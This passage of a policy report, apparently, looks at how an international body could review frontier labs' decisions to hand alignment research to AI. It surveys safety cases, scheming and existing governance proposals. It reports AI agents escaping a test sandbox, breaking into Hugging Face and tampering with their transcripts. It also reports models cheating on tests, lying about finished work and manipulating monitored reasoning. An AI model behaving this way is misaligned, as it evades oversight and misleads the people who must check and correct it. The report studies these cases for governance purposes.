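# Designing an international body to review decisions to hand AI alignment research to AI

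## What would be handed to AI, and why should outsiders review the decision?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now plan to give AI systems a growing share. At some point a lab may come to rely on the results without being able to check them fully. A decision to do that is a handoff. An international review body could examine the lab's case for a handoff before the lab acted on it. No international body has that mandate today, so anyone designing one has to draw on institutions with other purposes and proposals with somewhat different aims.

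### Alignment, safety cases and scheming

Developers create an AI model by repeating a fairly simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, with vast computing power, and they only partly understand the result. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed". He wants a model to try to do the task it is given, and also to hold to decent principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. Holding to principles is harder, because training covers only some situations, a more capable model keeps meeting others, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how behaviour carries over.

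*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of failure from the summer of 2026. OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools), each working in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. According to Pachocki, they obeyed one limit, against manipulating people, but broke others in the same spirit.

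Much of the research that tries to prevent this looks like ordinary experimental science, in which researchers change the training, run tests and compare the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research. He is fairly optimistic that people can judge it when AI does it, since they have a decent record of judging normal science. He is less sure about conceptual alignment research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, and where experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

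A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A lab might argue that a model can run experiments on a certain network without sabotaging them, and support this with test results, monitoring logs and reasons for thinking the tests are relevant. For an AI that will do alignment research, the most important claim is that it is not scheming. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that cheats on a test because training rewarded cheating is misbehaving, but not necessarily scheming by this definition. A scheming model would behave well while people watched and might sabotage the research meant to expose it.

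Recursive self-improvement makes this urgent. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the iteration that Good left implicit, in which one system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Ord worries that capabilities may then speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and everyone else's ability to respond. Human alignment researchers are few and slow by comparison, which is Carlsmith's main reason for wanting to automate their work. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI, once the lab deploys it, helps produce evidence that the next is not scheming. The plan requires the first AI to be honest and each generation to be only a small step beyond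 the last, and an early error can carry through to later generations.

### From assistant to handoff

A lab hands alignment research to AI gradually. At first, the AI is an assistant. A researcher decides what to do, asks the AI to write some code or diagnose a crashed experiment, and reviews the result.

Further along, the AI does research and people check it. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company gave a group of AI agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measure how much they close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.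 But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a later case of the same degree, in which automated researchers retrained another model to remove faults that people had already described. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (about 2.4%) for cheating, and none of the confirmed attempts ended up as a reported method. That is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor worked after the fact, and the paper warns that without benchmarks the automated researchers have nothing to improve against. People could check this work because they had a measure of success before it began.

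At the far end, people accept the AI's judgement unchecked. The most useful definition for this degree is Ryan Greenblatt's definition of "deferring to AIs", in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. People defer when they have AI systems do "virtually all of the work" of developing successors that are both more capable and aligned, manage outside risks (such as a rival's badly aligned AI or terrorist misuse), and make the strategic decisions. Under full deference, people use and trust the AI for everything, and they no longer have control, meaning they would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be seeking power for its own ends. Both the trust and the loss of control are matters of degree. A lab might defer on a few tasks and keep checking the rest, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

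Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly, for the point where people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. He separates this from the AI's skill, since an AI could match or far exceed the best human alignment researchers while people went on supervising it. A review body therefore could not tell from a capability test alone that a handoff had happened, and would have to look at who checks which work.

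Reviewing the decision may be awkward in practice, because a handoff can happen without anyone deciding on it. In the late stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people still steer, allocate resources and read the results, much as a funding agency reads reports from its grantees. Meanwhile, the AI systems invent the metrics, propose the research directions and increasingly write the safety assessment itself. People are formally in charge, but the AI makes the important judgements. A rule that required review only when a lab announced a handoff would probably miss this.

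### How far the labs have gone

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Chan and colleagues present this figure first in their evidence, and their author list is unusual in including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The figure is Anthropic's measurement of itself, and it covers all AI research and development, so it does not show how much alignment research AI does. Because people still supervised the work, the figure tracks the very fast spread of the middle degree, where AI does the work and people check it.

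OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) explains that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than the intern. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

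Neither company says it has handed alignment research over to AI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely. However, Lermen (2026) cites Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

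If they got there, Chan and colleagues estimate, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The labs now employ thousands. Whether this would set off an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress in months or less, depends partly on the returns to research effort, a quantity called r. Progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades. The estimates they rely on run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r is in that range, research is fully automated and there are no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

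That claim depends on many conditions, and the data behind r are thin. If experiments need computing power in proportion to ever larger training runs, the limited evidence points against an explosion driven by software alone. A large training run can also still take three months or more. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a July 2025 workshop whose participants could not agree on whether progress would speed up or level off. They doubted that new data would settle the question, because each camp reads the data through its own assumptions. The case for reviewing a handoff holds even without an explosion. It requires only that labs will want to trust AI with work they cannot check, and the evidence for that is much better.

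Meanwhile, checking AI's work is getting harder. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can manipulate their written reasoning and partly because they can do more without it. Chan and colleagues add that as people take less part in the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and lose the expertise to do so. Badly aligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors.

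### The case for outside review

A lab that decides on a handoff is judging its own case, under pressure to say yes. Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A lab can also accept weak evidence from itself. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very low risk from automated research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had maxed out most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore rested the claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 may well have been right, and insiders know the system best, but they worked for the company that wanted the answer, and a handoff would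 depend on a far larger claim.

The harm could also cross borders. A national regulator can choose to protect foreigners but does not answer to them, which is the argument for an international reviewer. Lehane concedes that failures of the most capable systems could have consequences far beyond the country that develops them. Kahn reports evidence of a small precedent, in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and the company did not disclose it. In the worst case Chan and colleagues consider, AI systems outside human control form persistent networks on other people's machines. They also warn that, even without a malfunction, if a state could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military advantage, its rivals might threaten it or take preemptive action.

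Another reason for outside review is that people everywhere would bear the risks and should have a chance to consent to them. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend in part on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Greenblatt's definition of a handoff covers strategic decisions as well as research, so someone has to decide whom the AI answers to. Greenblatt wants the AI to stay open to correction by some group of people or an institution that people ultimately run, and gives a component of the US government as an example. People in other countries might reasonably ask for a say in that choice. An international body would provide only limited consent, because it would represent governments, and some governments represent few of their citizens. This argument has more bearing on who sits on the body than on how well it assesses a safety case.

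### The case against

Review takes time, and a careful lab may have little to spare. Anthropic would welcome a slowdown in principle but warns that one which only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Greenblatt guesses that AI systems which start out well enough aligned would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, perhaps a month. A month-long review could use up that lead. Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Kahn finds this argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The objection that review takes too long has force when a reckless rival is close behind, but otherwise delay is closer to a benefit. Greenblatt thinks that deferring to AI in a rush carries huge risks and that more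 time for safety work would be highly preferable.

Security officials would probably object first that reviewers could leak secrets. To judge a handoff, reviewers may need to see training methods, security arrangements and perhaps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief would gain more the closer a lab is to self-improvement, and an international body would draw its staff from countries that are competing with one another. Lehane wants independent assessment in the United States to come under federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information, which suggests that even a domestic scheme calls for caution. But labs do not reject all outside access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk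 assessment teams. It would be harder to give such access to people whom a rival government may have sent.

False assurance seems the most serious of the three objections, because better security or a faster timetable would not fix it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could yield safety assessments that are convincing and catastrophically wrong even if no AI is scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. The studies in a safety case may also come from copies of one model and share its blind spots, in which case ten agreeing results would be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. There is some evidence for this worry in present models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. International reviewers who read the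 same AI-written evidence would be exposed to the same errors, even though they are independent of the lab, and their approval would make others less inclined to check again. This objection also counts against letting the lab decide alone. It suggests that a review body should gather some evidence of its own and be free to conclude that nobody can tell whether a handoff is safe.

### Who reviews such decisions now

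According to CSET, what the public learns about automated research still depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure by the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses internally for research or do not specify which indicators it must report. Some outside review does happen, though. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and has since published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at the company in October 2026.

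People inside the labs have begun to ask for something firmer. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety bars for continued development, and says that government agencies, a network of private auditors or international bodies could enforce them. Anthropic notes that the terms of a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Neither names a specific institution to enforce the bars or adjudicate a pause.

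## Which international bodies exist or have been proposed?

Three years earlier, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leaders, had suggested a model for such an institution in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a system. Its jurisdiction could have covered a handoff even if the company had nothing to release, because it would have begun when a project crossed the threshold. *Governance of superintelligence* is about superintelligence in general, though, and does not discuss handing over alignment research. It suggests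 that companies begin voluntarily and that individual countries follow, but governments have not created the authority.

Most later proposals would be harder to apply to a handoff. Some apply when a company releases a model, but a handoff takes place inside the company, perhaps months before a release or with a model that customers never use. Others would set standards or publish findings but could not make a lab wait. This report therefore uses each institution's proposed powers to infer whether it could review a handoff.

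The most restrictive recent design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They drafted an agreement for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe applications. Because the parties do not trust one another, the draft relies heavily on verification, meaning independent checks that each side is complying. The coalition would mostly prevent a handoff rather than review one, since a model good enough to take over alignment research would probably exceed the limits. It might still have to rule on a handoff eventually, because its own scientists would face much the same decision as a lab if they used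 AI to work out when development could safely resume.

### What the labs have asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI called four days apart for some way to slow AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which came first, on 4 June, argued that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development so that social institutions and alignment research could keep up. Scientific American quotes the passage in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. According to EM360Tech's summary of Anthropic's position, several labs would have to slow down together, so Anthropic was not offering to stop alone.

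When alignment research falls behind, a lab can either wait or give more of the research to AI. A shared pause would put a lab at less of a disadvantage if it waited, but the pause would cover a handoff only if its terms listed a handoff among the triggers.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* on 8 June that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. It should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", because companies and countries find it hard to escape competition on their own. Altman and Pachocki thought that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but they gave no date for setting up the organisation. In principle, it could use its power to slow development on a handoff of alignment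 research to AI. They did not specify what would count as a need to slow, or whether the organisation could order a lab to do so or only help governments agree.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that investors expected both companies to go public that year, and interpreted the two appeals as a warning that the matter would soon be beyond the companies' control. That interpretation may be too generous to the companies, but the expected share sales still strengthen the argument for outside authority, because a listed company that pauses by itself has to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders.

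By July 2026, Altman had called in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Access is a real incentive for a country with no frontier lab, but a weak one for a lab, which already has the model and would carry out the handoff. The forum could publish a damning analysis of a lab's plans, but nothing in Altman's outline would let it delay them.

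The labs have also considered overseeing themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares the idea to the regulator of American brokers and investment firms. Members of such a body might know about a coming handoff well before outsiders did. But they would be judging one another, and all three companies are American, so people in other countries would still have no say.

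Six days later OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which deals with automated research more directly than the company's earlier proposals. OpenAI wants to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop, and it asks the United States to lead other countries in developing shared standards.

OpenAI's plan would build on the network of national AI institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, and through national industry groups. One set of standards would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company. Another would cover human oversight,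 including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. The plan also calls for common severity levels for incidents. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover failures in tests as well as in the real world (Curi 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*).

The measure of autonomous research may be the most useful part for a review body. If labs reported it regularly, and it separated work that people check from work they don't, outsiders might notice an unannounced handoff. The rule on human review relates even more directly to handoffs, but the reviewers could presumably be the lab's own staff.

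The plan includes no power to act on the measurements. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses" and would involve no approval or mandatory review before release. Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as examples of areas where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

Respect for national authority does not fully explain this restraint. In June OpenAI had also published a blueprint for American policy, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes its view that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI wanted those evaluations to be mandatory for the most capable models and wanted CAISI to treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority. So even where one government had full authority,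 the company wanted outsiders to evaluate and advise but not decide. That position is hard to reconcile with an international organisation that can slow development, or with OpenAI's promise in September to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", since someone would have to make that decision. OpenAI's requests have become more detailed since 2023, but the institutions it proposes have become weaker.

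Both companies later discussed limits on their own work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can catch up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

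The 14-day wait is a small measure, but it is well timed, because a handoff would begin between finishing a model and setting it to work on its successors. Most of the other proposals don't address that interval. For now, Anthropic imposes the wait on itself and can presumably end it at any time. A review body could ask for the same wait and use it to examine the evidence.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people's own capabilities grew. Someone would have to judge whether that confidence was justified, which is close to what a review body would do when assessing a safety case. If each lab made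 that judgement alone, it would raise the limit whenever it thought it was ready.

### The Hugging Face incident and the UN's scientific panel

Much of the urgency in September came from OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to fully test their hacking abilities. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and gained administrator access, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

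OpenAI says that the incident did not result directly from recursive self-improvement, which seems right, since the agents were taking a security test and not developing a new model. It is still relevant to a handoff because the agents' activity extended to a research cluster, the kind of place where a lab would run automated alignment work. Agents that behaved this way after a handoff could interfere with the experiments meant to catch them. The incident also happened during an internal test, which a body that examined models only before public release would have had no reason to monitor.

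The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is probably the closest thing to an international reviewer today. It reports every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and writes shorter briefs on emerging issues. Its work will inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting due in New York in May 2027.

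The panel devoted its first brief, on 21 September 2026, to the Hugging Face incident and the wider research on misaligned agents. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel first criticised people for overlooking basic cybersecurity practices. It worried more deeply that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Today's safeguards might then fail once agents understood them well enough to plan around them. The panel looked at aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which already use incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered protections. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, cautioned that these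 practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

The incident ran from May to July, and an international group of scientists had published a pointed analysis of it by late September. That speed is encouraging, but the panel was studying an incident that had ended and that OpenAI had disclosed. To review a handoff, it would need to hear of the decision in advance and see evidence that the lab had kept private, but its job is to write reports. OpenAI did not disclose the episode with the German wiki page that Kahn describes, so a body that waited for companies to come forward could miss a lot. The panel's civilian remit could also become a problem if a government took over part of a lab's research for defence.

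### What governments have signed

On the day of the panel's brief, the leaders of Finland and Norway released a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The published list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories called for companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

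The power to convene states is unusual among these proposals. It would bring governments together at a particular moment without requiring them to agree beforehand on what they would do, though it would not stop a lab. Whether a handoff would trigger a meeting would depend on the threshold. A score on a capability test would be the easy choice, but it would not show whether people still checked the AI's work. A threshold based on unchecked research would fit better but would be much harder to measure. The appeal for testing before deployment might also miss a handoff, because the signatories do not say whether a lab "deploys" a model when it uses it only for its own research.

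They also have little direct power over the companies concerned. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan did not sign, and only five of the ten countries in OpenAI's standards plan did. The signatories asked UN members only to explore an institution, which a working group could do for years.

The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September. Altman was due to speak, including about OpenAI's standards plan. The meeting did not create a review body. In principle, the Council could give such a body more authority than any voluntary declaration could, because it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. However, any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they include the United States and China, where most frontier labs are.

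In November a smaller group of governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google was not among the initial signatories. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misalignment and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository for them.

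One proposal gives a role in this work to an existing body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A review body would need to compare results from different evaluators, and the network could make that easier. But judging whether a particular lab may rely on research it cannot check would take much more than comparable results.

The signatories' promise to comply strictly with safety standards "across the model lifecycle" is more relevant to a handoff. They accepted oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. A model's lifecycle plausibly includes the months when a lab uses it only internally, so the promise covers more than a rule about release would. But "competent national authorities" must set or recognize the standards. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the obvious authority is American, and the United States did not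 sign. No authority has yet written a standard for handoffs, so the two companies have promised compliance but have no handoff standard to follow.

Britain has the newest plan. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to present the country as an honest broker between governments. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office named the deal the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) and put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham wants agreement that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The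 UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise.

After talking to the institute and the heads of AI labs, he warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human participation. This reason for urgency is close to the subject of a handoff. A compact among G20 members would also include both the United States and China, which neither the Finnish and Norwegian appeal nor the Paris declaration did. But so far the plan is for an agreement, without a permanent institution. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) supports a British effort to prevent loss of control and warns that it needs the support of both powers.

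Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and the signatories of the September appeal adopted nearly the same one. Taken literally, it would forbid a full handoff, because under Greenblatt's definition people who fully defer to AI no longer have control. A review body would then have nothing to approve. It would instead investigate whether a lab had made a full handoff anyway, perhaps while people kept formal authority over research they no longer understood. If governments want to allow a handoff when the evidence is good enough, they will need a principle with an exception, and no government has proposed one.

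The table sets out the main proposals, along with the existing UN panel. The last column is inference.

| Date | Who | Powers | Could it reach a handoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Inspect, audit, test and restrict large AI projects | Yes, if the project is over the threshold |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel (existing) | Report and advise | It could assess one, but has no power to delay it |
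| 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Limit training and dangerous research, with verification | It would mostly prevent one |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic | Option of a slowdown across several labs | Only if the terms name it as a trigger |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Help the world slow development when needed | In principle, but with no procedure yet |
| July 2026 | Altman | Set standards, analyse risks, offer access to participants | It could criticise one |
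| 21 September 2026 | OpenAI | Shared measures and incident reports, no approvals | It could help detect one |
| 21 September 2026 | Leaders led by Finland and Norway | Explore a body to set standards, enable verification and convene states | If a threshold covers unchecked research |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris signatories | Common evaluations, with oversight by national authorities | Only through a national authority |
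| 30 November 2026 | UK government | G20 agreement on control, openness and independent checks | Unclear; read literally, it would forbid a full one |

### The United States and China

The United States has opposed the kind of institution OpenAI described in 2023. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to impose centralised control or global governance on AI.

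Since then Washington has shown more interest in managing AI risks, but through other channels. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to like a voluntary scheme, welcomes it in many respects but thinks it leaves other questions of frontier governance unanswered. The commitment gives foreign governments no role in deciding what an American lab may do. OpenAI's standards plan, which would put the United States in the lead and require no approvals, seems to fit this position and would probably meet less resistance in Washington than a new UN agency.

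In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its seat. The proposal covered cooperation and coordinating rules, but not inspecting a lab's case for automating its safety research.

The United States and China have made most progress by talking to each other directly. The weekend before the Security Council meeting, Curi reports, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that posed a national security risk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

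Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of agreeing on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

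An incident channel requires little of either side, since neither has to reveal how its models work or let in the other's inspectors. But it is poorly suited to handoffs, because a handoff becomes an incident only if it goes wrong, and by then a warning may come too late. The two governments could extend the channel by agreeing to notify each other before one of their labs hands alignment research to AI. That would give the other side time to object, but it might also alarm a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive military lead. Independent evidence that the lab had its systems under control would probably make a notice more reassuring, but the current dialogue includes nobody who could supply it.

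A review body could start without the US or Chinese government if labs volunteered. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted independent evaluation in principle by signing the Paris declaration. But no Chinese company has signed it, and the US government could still object to foreign reviewers seeing an American lab's most sensitive work.

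## Which existing institution is the best model?

Even a body that labs joined voluntarily would need a way of working, and most proposals borrow one from an older institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function. Nobody designed these models with a handoff in mind, so the last column of the table is inference.

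| Model | Familiar example | What it could do about a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarise what researchers know about handoffs in general |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7 and G20 | Agree that labs should seek review |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Check that national regulators review handoffs properly |
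| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Inspect the lab |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Coordinate a response if one went wrong |
| International joint research | CERN | Repeat the lab's experiments and develop new tests |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Offer access to AI as a reward for accepting review |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the UN's panel now tries to. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. One institution could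 combine several of these roles. A handoff mainly concerns the Governance Organization, which might check a lab's compliance, and the Safety Project, which might have the expertise to understand the work being checked.

The IAEA, CERN, ICAO and the network of national AI institutes offer the most to copy, though the network doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven models. The simplest way to compare the four is to consider how each would handle the same request.

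An American lab might want its newest model to take over most of its alignment research. The model would choose the problems, run the experiments and write the safety assessment of its successor, while people read summaries. In its safety case, the lab would state facts, such as which model will do the work, on which computers, and how much of the output people will check. It would also report results, including tests in which the model had chances to sabotage research and did not take them. It would then argue from both that the model is very unlikely to be scheming. A reviewer could confirm every fact, repeat every test and still find the argument unconvincing.

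### The request at the IAEA

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its safeguards are meant to ensure that countries without nuclear weapons do not move material from civil nuclear facilities into military programmes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each safeguards tool. The first is a declaration, which the agency calls a physical inventory listing. Each facility counts and measures all its nuclear material and reports the type, quantity, location and form, along with any changes since the last report.

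Analysts then compare the declaration with what inspectors find. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 40 and ships 30, it should hold 110. If inspectors find 107, someone has to explain the missing three. A small gap may be measurement error, but a larger one may mean someone has diverted material. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved or tampered with the material.

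Inspectors also compare the design information a state has submitted with the building as it stands, which helps them work out where material could leave unnoticed. Where an agreement allows it, they take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the agency schedules routine inspections based on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through, without waiting for something suspicious. It can start a special inspection when it lacks the information to do its job. Its standard agreement with states obliges it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, cites this clause as a precedent.

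About once a year, the agency reaches a conclusion about each state. It draws on what the state has declared, what inspectors have collected, and other information such as news reports, scientific articles and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because these sources overlap, which lets the agency detect a false declaration by comparing it with information the state does not control.

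Krawec looks for AI counterparts to 24 of these tools and considers how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

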